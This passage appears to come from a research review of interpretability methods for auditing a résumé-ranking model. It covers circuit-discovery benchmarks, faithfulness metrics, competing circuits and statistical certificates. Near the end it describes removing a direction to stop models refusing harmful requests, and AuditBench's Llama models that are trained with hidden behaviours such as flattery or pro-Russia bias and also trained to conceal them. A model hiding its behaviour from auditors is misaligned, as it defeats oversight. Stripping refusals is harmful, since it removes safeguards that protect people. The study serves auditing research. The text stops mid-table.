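where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. Suppose the ranking model has an average logit difference of 1.4, which falls to −0.6 when the auditor ablates everything. If the circuit alone gives 1.0, its faithfulness is 1.6/2.0 = 0.8.

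A circuit can score high on faithfulness just by being large, since the whole network always scores 1. The benchmark therefore takes each method's ranking of the connections, builds circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%, and plots faithfulness against size. It summarises the curve with two measures. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit without the components that work against the right answer may produce that answer more strongly than the full model does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises differences in both directions, and 0 is best. To explain an applicant's score, an auditor needs the parts that lowered it as well as those that raised it, so CMD suits her better.

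Random rankings give a baseline for the CMD. If random circuits recover nothing until they contain half the connections, and faithfulness then rises steadily to 1, the CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Random rankings do score 0.75 on GPT-2 small.

CMD gives little weight to the small circuits that an auditor has time to study, because they take up very little of the horizontal axis. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 2% and matched the model from 5% upwards, its CMD would be only about 0.035. In GPT-2 small, 2% is already about 640 connections.

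### Attribution ranks first

The benchmark has four tasks: the sentences with two names, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, and a small transformer trained to contain a known circuit. Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual, which supplies the replacement activations. The table shows the CMD for some combinations.

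| Method | Two names, GPT-2 small | Two names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Llama | Easy science, Llama | Hard science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| With integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Mask optimization | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |
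| Real patch of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Attribution to neurons | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients that varies the input and recomputes the later activations had the best average on both measures. Plain edge attribution patching did about as well or slightly better on the Llama tasks in the table, with a fraction of the computation. Mask optimization, which uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep, was competitive on the two-name task but needed too much memory for the larger models.

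Information flow routes performed much worse than the leading methods. On the two-name task they did worse than random rankings in Gemma (0.75 against 0.69) and Llama (0.83 against 0.74). The test puts them at a disadvantage because they trace everything that fed the final state, while the score counts only what differs between a prompt and its counterfactual. Attribution to neurons is also at a disadvantage, because the benchmark counts all the outgoing connections of each included neuron toward the circuit's size, so a circuit can include only a few neurons before reaching the size limit.

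Real patching did poorly in Qwen, which is more surprising because attribution only estimates what patching measures. Mueller and colleagues note that they used fewer examples for patching because it is slow, and that patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the benchmark to test a different rule for computing gradients. Its baselines rank in a similar order. Averaged over five sets of Llama tasks, plain edge attribution scores 0.08 and attribution to neurons scores 0.41, even with integrated gradients.

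*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contradicts this ranking. It studied how the Pythia models, a family of small open models, copy a token from earlier in a sequence. In models with more than 160 million parameters, circuits found with integrated gradients kept only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79% to 99%. Attribution methods such as integrated gradients score each connection separately, so the highest-scoring connections may not form an unbroken path from input to output. ACDC tests each connection after removing those it has already rejected.

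The two results may be compatible. ACDC's circuits contained roughly 3% to 9% of the connections in these models, a range that contributes little to the benchmark's area. Makou and colleagues also measured accuracy, which requires the right token to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, while a logit difference compares only two tokens. An auditor who needs a small circuit should therefore not rely on attribution scores alone.

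### Finding a variable inside an activation

In the benchmark's second track, researchers propose a simple algorithm that the model might follow, then look for the part of an activation that holds one of the algorithm's variables. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1, while adding 30 and 47 does not. If part of an activation holds the carried digit, then replacing that part while the model adds 17 and 25 with the same part from when it adds 30 and 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of these replacements that produce the predicted answer.

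The methods differ in how they divide up the activation. Distributed alignment search learns its own directions, while the other methods take existing units, such as SAE features or neurons (here, the individual numbers in any activation), and learn which of them to replace. The table gives averages over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

| What the researchers replace | Carried digit | Country of a city | Position of the right option, easy science |
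|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from alignment search | 54% | 58% | 74% |
| Selected neurons | 47% | 53% | 69% |
| Selected SAE features | 38% | 50% | 55% |
| The whole activation | 35% | 47% | 47% |

Alignment search did best overall, and SAE features did no better than neurons. The gap between neurons and SAE features on the carried digit narrows when each method is measured at its best layer, where neurons score 58% and SAE features score 55%. None of the methods found a carried digit in Gemma, which may not use one.

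The result is less discouraging for SAEs than it looks. Alignment search trains its directions on the same kind of replacement that the benchmark scores, and Makelov and colleagues showed that such training can find a direction the model does not normally use. Every variable is also specified in advance, so the benchmark doesn't test whether SAEs can help find new ones. But an auditor who already suspects that the ranking model uses sex has little reason to look for it with an SAE first.

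### What the 2025 shared task added

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for other researchers to improve on these scores. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits.

One team's best entry averaged the scores from the three kinds of edge attribution with those from a form of mask optimization that started from attribution scores. Another team kept the attribution scores but resampled the data many times and discarded connections whose average effect changed sign across samples, then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the most positive ones. A third team scored whole paths. The table shows the CPR (higher is better) on the two-name task.

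| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, public test set | 1.85 | 1.63 | 2.08 |
| Integrated gradients, private test set | 1.89 | 1.73 | 2.04 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | – |
| Stable connections | 1.89 | 1.71 | 2.39 |
| Whole paths | 2.24 | 0.35 | – |

Arad and colleagues present all their scores as private-test results, but their baseline figures match the public-test figures in the original benchmark paper. The combined method still does better than the baseline's private-test results on both models. The gains from choosing stable connections disappear in GPT-2 small and Qwen but remain in Llama.

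The baselines' CMD was already close to zero, which left less room for improvement. The combined method lowered CMD from 0.05 to 0.04 on multiple choice with Qwen. Choosing stable connections usually matched the best baselines, but its CMD was 0.45 on multiple choice with Llama, compared with 0.09 for plain edge attribution.

Combining methods probably helps because their errors differ. If one approximation overrates a connection and the others do not, averaging lowers its rank. For the other team's entry, Arad and colleagues suggest that dropping inconsistent connections acts as regularization, because it removes parts with strong effects on only some prompts. This filter might also remove a head that raises men's scores and lowers women's, because the head's effect is inconsistent across résumés. An auditor can avoid this by always inserting the activation from the man's résumé into the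 run on the woman's, so that the effect has the same sign in every pair.

In the second track, one team added non-linear functions to alignment search. This raised the score for finding a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%, but did not improve the score for the carried digit. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find variables that the model does not contain, so the gain needs further checks.

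### Networks with a known circuit

A faithfulness score does not show which connections a method missed or wrongly included. To measure these errors, Mueller and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers of four heads to perform the two-name task through a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. They scored each method by AUROC, which here is the probability that the method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it.

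| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 |
| Mask optimization | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Attribution to neurons | 0.30 |
| Real patch of each connection | 0.28 |

Information flow routes do as well here as the method with the best average faithfulness, which suggests that their low faithfulness scores partly reflect how the benchmark tests circuits. Real patches score well below chance (0.5). A shortage of data does not explain this, because too few examples would normally move a score towards 0.5. The result comes from only one small network, but it is a reason not to treat single patches as conclusive evidence about a circuit.

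AUROC combines misses and false inclusions, and even a score of 0.81 allows many of both. Suppose 20 of a network's 1,000 connections belong to the circuit. At one cut-off, a method with this score might find 13 of the 20 and wrongly include 196 of the other 980. An auditor would then have 209 connections to examine, and about one in 16 would belong to the circuit.

Results on compiled networks are much better, although they depend on what researchers count as the right answer. In tests by Conmy and colleagues, ACDC recovered two compiled circuits perfectly, but only when it replaced activations with zeros. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain why in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. In one of the networks, which calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x, a connection from the input to an attention head supplies only the position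 of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's value with its value from another input changes nothing, and ACDC removes the connection. ACDC keeps the connection when the replacement is zero, because that deletes the position information.

Conmy and colleagues had counted that connection as part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues counted only the connections that matter when their values are replaced with values from other inputs. By that standard, ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits with no misses or false inclusions at the right threshold. These networks are tiny, and exact programs determine their weights, so the result shows that the methods can work but not how often they fail in a trained language model.

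*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trains a second network on labelled circuits to predict circuits in new models, and adds eight compiled examples to an existing collection. The paper presents its results as preliminary and does not claim to outperform other methods.

### How the test changes the score

As the compiled networks illustrate, a circuit has no single faithfulness score. Miller and colleagues list six choices a researcher has to make when measuring faithfulness, including whether to ablate components or connections, what to replace them with, and whether to ablate at every token. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same choices.

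They then retested the circuit for the two-name task, which had retained 87% of the logit difference in the original test. Ablating connections instead of components raised the score substantially. When the test used the circuit's own token positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with those from another input instead of with averages, and when they ablated at every token instead of using the circuit's own positions. The order of the names and the number of sentences used for the averages also affected the score.

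A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 1.5/2.25 = 67%, while averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Averaging the percentages also gave a much higher score in the two-name task. Scores on single prompts varied widely there, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while failing on many individual inputs. An auditor who has to explain one applicant's rejection should check the circuit on that applicant's résumé.

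Makou and colleagues found that how researchers run the circuit can have an even larger effect. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections that ACDC had selected. Since testing exact connections lowered the score here but raised it for the two-name circuit, an auditor can't correct for the difference with a rule of thumb and has to run the test that matches her claim.

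Results can also change with the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used edge attribution on one version of the two-name task to find circuits with 5% of GPT-2's connections, then tested them on other versions. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on similar sentences, −0.41 on sentences with filler text, and −0.62 on sentences that mentioned three people. The circuit scored poorly even on similar sentences, but the drop shows that a score on one set of prompts may be a poor predictor of the score on another.

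Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing a component's output with its average over similar sentences tests only whether the component helps the model choose between names, while replacing it with zeros also tests whether the component helps the model answer with a name at all. The auditor of the ranking model should therefore take replacement values from other résumés in the same prompt format.

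### Random circuits, resampling and intervals

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposed statistical tests for circuits based on three criteria: a circuit should preserve the model's performance, contain everything critical to the task, and be as small as possible. One test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than a chosen share of random circuits, such as 90%. A circuit that is better than exactly 90% of them has a probability of $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of beating all 50 in a random sample, so beating all 50 is good evidence that the true share is above 90%. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) applied this test to its own circuits on three tasks and concluded that their faithfulness was not due to chance.

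Outperforming random circuits is easy because most of them do almost nothing, so reports are more informative if they also measure how far a circuit falls short of the full model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports both comparisons for a circuit that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. On one kind of label, the full model preferred the right answer by a margin of 0.55. A circuit of 79 heads fell short of this margin by 0.28, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.50, while a random set of about the same size fell short by 0.65. The circuit is clearly better than chance, but the interval includes both a small loss and the loss of nearly the entire margin.

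These tests take the circuit as given. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested whether the same method would find the same circuit again. They drew 100 new samples from each dataset, with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each sample. They compared every pair of circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56, equivalent to two circuits of 20 connections each sharing about 14. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which would require about 18 shared connections.

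Part of the variation comes from the network itself. In GPT-2 small, the measured effect of a connection typically varied between prompts by about half its average. Edge attribution's estimates varied more, often by more than their average. Results also depended on the version of edge attribution and its settings, and in one Llama model, different combinations produced circuits with almost no overlap.

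The Llama circuits had only 3 to 33 connections, though, and on the two-name task they disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits that match the full model more closely may be more stable. The index also counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core. An auditor could resample her résumés in the same way and prioritize the connections that appear in nearly every circuit.

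### From one-word answers to open-ended behaviour

The ranking model's task resembles the benchmark tasks in that the model answers with one of two tokens and the auditor can pair résumés that differ in one detail. The scores therefore support starting with edge attribution, with integrated gradients if she has the compute for the extra passes. They are weaker evidence about how much of the mechanism she will find. In Llama 3.1 8B, the CMD for plain edge attribution was 0.01 on the two-name task and arithmetic, but 0.18 on hard science questions. A résumé of 1,000 tokens may be harder still, and the largest model in the benchmark has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 3 70B.

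The benchmark also includes only tasks that the models perform well, whereas an auditor often studies rare or unwanted behaviour. Such behaviour may have no natural pair of answers to compare. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier influences a later estimate. Before looking for a circuit, the researchers had to choose a metric and check that it tracked the behaviour. An auditor studying flattery or deception in a long answer would have to do the same, and a circuit can be faithful to a metric that doesn't capture the behaviour she cares about.

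A good score for locating a circuit does not mean that anyone understands it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test where a circuit is, but not whether an explanation of its components is right. It proposes a benchmark for such explanations, built on networks with known circuits.

A circuit with a high faithfulness score can also miss the effect the auditor is looking for. Suppose a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.95, and the logit difference falls by 2.0 when she ablates everything. The circuit leaves 5% of that drop, or 0.1, unexplained. If women's scores are 0.1 lower than men's on average, the whole gap could lie outside the circuit. She should therefore measure faithfulness on the gap itself, using pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's sex.

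## Whether a network has one mechanism to find, and what it costs to establish it

A circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour accurately without being the only one that does. Suppose an auditor finds 40 connections in the ranking model that account for the gap between men's and women's scores. A colleague using different settings finds 40 that account for it equally well, but only three connections appear in both sets. Each has evidence that her circuit is sufficient, but neither has shown that it is the one the model uses. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether it matters.

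### Every circuit in a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks so small that they could list the candidates. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, and it computed the exclusive-or of its inputs. Simpler logic gates can produce this function in several ways, for example

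$$A \oplus B \;=\; (A \lor B) \land \lnot (A \land B) \;=\; (A \land \lnot B) \lor (\lnot A \land B)$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Both formulas always give the right output, but their intermediate steps differ.

An exhaustive search tested every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that got every answer right. On average, there were 536 ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations, or about 45,500 interpretations across all 85 circuits.

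They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and using replacement tests to look for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. Across the two algorithms, 159 placements in the network passed, with at least one for each algorithm. A perfect score therefore did not determine the algorithm or its location.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection count separately. But preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

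Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. One reason to think so is that, in their experiments, networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. Those networks may have had less spare capacity for alternatives. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

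They also consider the reply that several explanations are acceptable if each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. This reply may satisfy a company that only wants to forecast the ranking model's scores. But if two equally good circuits give different answers, it is not enough for an auditor who has to tell a rejected applicant whether the model used her sex or her employment gap.

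### Competing circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for competing circuits in GPT-2, using the sentences with two names. They used gradient descent to find a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others set to zero. Then they searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500, and both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, which is 4.1% of the connections in either circuit and about twice what chance would produce. Further searches produced 20 good circuits with less and less in common. One circuit had only three connections, and searches that excluded any one of those three still produced good circuits.

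Chen and colleagues argue that this differs from self-repair, in which a backup head takes over after an ablation, because the competing circuits coexist while the model runs normally. Their evidence for coexistence is weaker, because they showed each circuit doing the task with the rest of the network switched off. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are disproportionately important, or the second circuit works only when other components are silent. The experiment does show that an auditor can't identify the mechanism in use just by finding a circuit that works in isolation.

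The number of alternatives may also depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons that suffice for an answer are common when a language model is unsure and less common when it is confident. If the same is true of the ranking model, decisions about applicants near the cut-off are the most likely to have several explanations. These applicants are also the most likely to ask for an explanation.

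### Different connections, same computation

Two circuits can have different connections and still perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for their copying task, using common tokens in some prompts and rare ones in others. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but each kind worked about as well on the other kind of token. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

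The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and used ablation to confirm that the two rules relied on different components. In these transformers, the same tests found different circuits that did different things. So in the Pythia models, the search probably picked different connections from a redundant set. The tests did not cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

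Other researchers have found circuits that are not interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices analysts must make, and the resulting circuits differed in function as well as structure. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared 136 pairs of task variants. For some pairs, including versions of the two-name task in all three models tested, neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other. The model may use different mechanisms for prompts that researchers group under one task.

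The two auditors of the ranking model can find out which case they are in by testing each auditor's circuit on the other's résumés and then testing the connections the circuits share. A more stable search method would not answer the question. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that produced circuits with an average overlap of 97.3% over 40 runs on each of 100 image classes, but a method that always returned the same one of two equally good circuits would have an overlap of 100%.

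### Equally accurate networks that need different numbers of parts

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare networks that perform the same task. They patch a set of components with activations from an input that calls for a different answer, and count a success if the network gives that answer. The circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

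Thirty small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, learned to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Each had six hidden units, so the researchers could test every subset. All 30 were 100% accurate. At a 90% threshold, ten needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

They did the same for attention heads in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same architecture that differ from each other only in random seed. They again used the sentences with two names as the task, and they swapped head outputs at the last token.

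| Model | Task accuracy | Best pair of heads succeeds | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 2 | 2 |

GPT-2 small needs three heads and the other five models need two, but its training differed in more than the seed. The differences among those five in the last column are better evidence that the seed alone can change the circuit size. The size can also change during training. In the model with seed 21, it went from two heads to three and back to two at the 95% threshold while accuracy stayed above 98%. An auditor who has examined one version of the ranking model can't assume her result holds for the next.

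These results also show that a strict enough criterion can single out one circuit. In each of the five seed models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed the 90% threshold.

The three heads in GPT-2 small all belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the same task, and they steer attention away from the repeated name. The two circuits are compatible because they support different claims. Swapping the three heads is enough to change which name the model outputs, but the model needs many more heads to produce the answer when everything else is ablated.

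### The distance to the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false

An auditor can test a claim about a mechanism on only a finite number of inputs. He et al. ask how many interventions the auditor needs. They define a certificate as a rule for when to stop testing and accept a claim. The probability that the rule accepts a false claim is at most $\alpha$, however long the test runs.

The answer depends on how easily her experiment can distinguish the actual mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim would be false. They call this the information distance:

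$$D^* = \max_{w}\; \min_{\theta'} \; \sum_a w_a \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(P^a_{\theta} \,\Vert\, P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the actual mechanism, and $\theta'$ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false. $P^a$ is the distribution of outcomes from intervention $a$, and $w_a$ is the share of trials the auditor spends on it. The distance is the average evidence per trial against the hardest alternative to rule out, when she divides her trials as well as possible. Any certificate that is sure to accept the true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

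$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough. For example, the researchers built two networks of four units, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs have exactly the same distribution two steps after any input. Testing inputs and outputs at that delay can never tell them apart. Recording one unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

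### A claim about three heads

Suppose the auditor of the ranking model has pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's sex. She runs the model on the woman's résumé, replaces the outputs of some heads with their outputs on the man's, and counts a success if this closes at least half the gap between the two scores. She claims that some set of at most three heads succeeds in more than 90% of pairs.

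Suppose the best set actually succeeds in 94%. The nearest mechanism that would make the claim false is one in which this set succeeds in exactly 90%. Each success makes 94% more likely relative to 90% by a factor of 0.94/0.90, or 1.04, and each failure makes it less likely by a factor of 0.06/0.10, or 0.6. The average evidence per trial, in natural logarithms, is

$$D^* = 0.94 \ln\frac{0.94}{0.90} + 0.06 \ln\frac{0.06}{0.10} = 0.0409 - 0.0306 \approx 0.0102$$

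With an error rate of 5%, $\ln(1/0.05)$ is 3.00, so she needs at least 293 interventions on average. She will need more in practice, because she doesn't know which set is best or how often it succeeds. The table shows what He and colleagues needed for the same threshold and error rate in a recurrent network with 42 candidate sets.

| Success rate of the best set | Lower bound | Median number of interventions used |
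|---|---|---|
| 94% | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 90.25% | 85,600 | 328,000 |

Halving the gap between the success rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. At one second per intervention, the test in the first row takes 21 minutes and the one in the last row takes nearly four days. The auditor can save most of this time by choosing a threshold well below the success rate she expects, but the result then supports a weaker claim.

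It is quicker to test every candidate on one batch of prompts and accept the claim if the best one passes, but the best of many candidates often passes by luck. In the GPT-2 models, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates accepted no such claims in 3,600 simulated audits.

### Predicting the cost of an audit

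He and colleagues then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families. The tasks were the sentences with two names, capitals of countries, and multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. Not every model did every task, which left 16 combinations. For each one, they followed the same steps:

1. Swap each head separately on 256 pairs of prompts, then build larger sets from the heads with the strongest effects.
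2. Estimate the success rates of the best sets on new pairs, usually 4,000.
3. Write down the claims, the candidate sets and the predicted number of interventions. Each claim states that at most $k$ heads suffice at one of seven thresholds, from 50% to 98%.
4. Test each claim on newly drawn prompts until the evidence is strong enough or the budget runs out.
5. Check the accepted set on a further sample of 5,000 to 20,000 pairs.

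They registered 224 claims and audited 223, leaving out one that was predicted to exceed the budget. They certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Every accepted set exceeded its threshold in the final check. The three claims they did not certify were all about the smallest model at the 98% threshold, where the best sets succeeded only 98.0% to 98.1% of the time.

The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 196 of the 220 certified claims, or 89%. The researchers had designed the ranges to contain 80%, so the ranges were slightly too wide. An auditor could use a similar pilot to tell a company in advance roughly how much testing a claim will need. But the search and pilot are a large part of the total work. They took about 8 million interventions, compared with 335,000 for the certificates themselves, although most of the 8 million needed less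 computation because they reused stored activations.

Showing that no smaller set suffices takes much more computation, because the auditor has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads took between 672 and 2,560 interventions per model at the 90% threshold. Ruling out all pairs took 110,000 to 330,000, or about two per pair. Llama 3 70B has 13 million pairs of heads, so ruling them all out would take about 300 days at the same rate and one second per intervention. The exact circuit size at this threshold is known for six of the 16 combinations. On capitals, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion needed exactly three.

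They also certified that, in five models, removing a direction stopped the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. Certification took only 120 to 200 interventions per model after the search for the direction. Refusal rates fell from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. However, they counted a response as a refusal only if its first 12 tokens contained a phrase such as "I cannot", so an incoherent answer would also have counted as a success.

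The paper is a recent preprint, and other researchers have had little time to check its proofs or repeat its audits. Each certificate covers only the stated claim, components and prompts. The language-model circuits consist of attention heads at the last token, so they leave out MLP blocks and earlier positions. The prompts come from a few templates, and a certificate for them does not extend to other ways of asking the same question. A certificate that one set of three heads suffices does not rule out another set of three that does equally well.

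### What a justified choice of target should record

When an auditor reports a target, a reader needs to know what she has established and what could still be true instead. *Explanation Multiplicity* considers this problem for explanations that a company files with a regulator. If reasonable analysts can reach different circuits from the same model, the filing should let a reader see which choices led to this one. For the ranking model, the record might look like this:

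| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Swapping three named heads closes at least half the gap between a woman's and a man's score in more than 90% of résumé pairs. |
| Alternatives excluded | No single head does this. The auditor has not tested all pairs or ruled out other sets of three. |
| Interventions allowed | Replacing head outputs at the last token with those from a résumé that differs only in sex, in one fixed version of the model and one prompt format. |
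| Error rate | At most 5% for each of the two claims, so at most 10% that either is false. |

The claim needs a threshold and a definition of success, because changing either can change the number of heads. It should also be clear whether the heads are sufficient, necessary or the smallest possible set, since each needs different evidence.

The alternatives are the most important entry for the dispute about uniqueness. An auditor who has found only one sufficient set should call it a sufficient set, not the mechanism. To call it the mechanism, she has to search for other sufficient sets, for instance with a penalty on overlap, and test whether they do the same thing. She should also list other explanations for the effect, such as any difference between the paired résumés besides sex.

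The entry on interventions sets the limits of the search. A circuit made of heads can't show that an MLP block has no role, and a test with matched résumés may give a different result from one that uses zeros. The auditor should make these choices before the final test, then run it on résumés she did not use in the search.

The error rate should cover all the claims she reports. If she tests 20 claims at 5% each, one could be false on average even if she follows the procedure perfectly. She can keep the chance of any false claim below 5% by testing each at 0.25%. This raises $\ln(1/\alpha)$ from 3.00 to 5.99, which only doubles the minimum number of interventions per claim.

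## Whether tracing helps auditors find behaviour they have not named

Attribution explains outputs that somebody has already picked out, so it can't lead an auditor to behaviour that none of those outputs shows. Suppose the ranking model gives a high score to any résumé that names one recruitment agency, and only one résumé in 10,000 names it. There is about a two in three chance that none of the auditor's 4,000 résumés names the agency. If none does, she has no suspicious score to trace, and the features responsible may have been inactive in every run she has recorded.

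One reply is that tracing belongs to a later stage of the audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose using convenient tools to suggest hypotheses and more resource-intensive ones, such as attribution graphs, to check them. If somebody submits a résumé with the agency's name, the auditor will see a surprisingly high score, and tracing back from that score could lead her to the name, which she had never suspected. Tracing can therefore find an unknown cause, but only if she already has the answer it caused. She could also trace answers picked at random, but this behaviour is so rare that nearly all of that work would be wasted.

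Researchers can test how well auditors find unnamed behaviour by planting it in a model and hiding it from them.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* provides 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. One version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but responds normally to everyone else, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

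The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. Many of these models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them to conceal it, either by supervised fine-tuning on replies that didn't reveal it or by KTO, which also penalised replies that did. The two ways of planting and two ways of concealing each behaviour produced 56 models.

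The investigator is a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the target model, set the target's system prompt and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeds if a second language model judges any of them correct. Allowing ten guesses is generous, but the same rule applies to every tool. With 16 runs per model, each tool's score is based on 896 runs.

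Five of the tools use the model's internals. Three of these read fixed places on 50 generic prompts:

- The SAE tool returns the 50 strongest features at each token in layer 50, and drops tokens whose features have no common theme.
- The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to layer 50, and keeps the positions where the resulting prediction differs most from the final one.
- The activation oracle answers five queries about each token in layer 40.

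The other two steer the model at layer 40, one towards honesty and one towards confessing, and show the investigator the steered reply next to the normal one.

### Scores with and without access to the internals

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
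| Supplying the start of the reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools need no access to the model's internals. In text completion, for example, the target model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant, so its training not to confess may have less effect. The technique helped only when another language model wrote varied prompts for it.

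How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained the model to hide it | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
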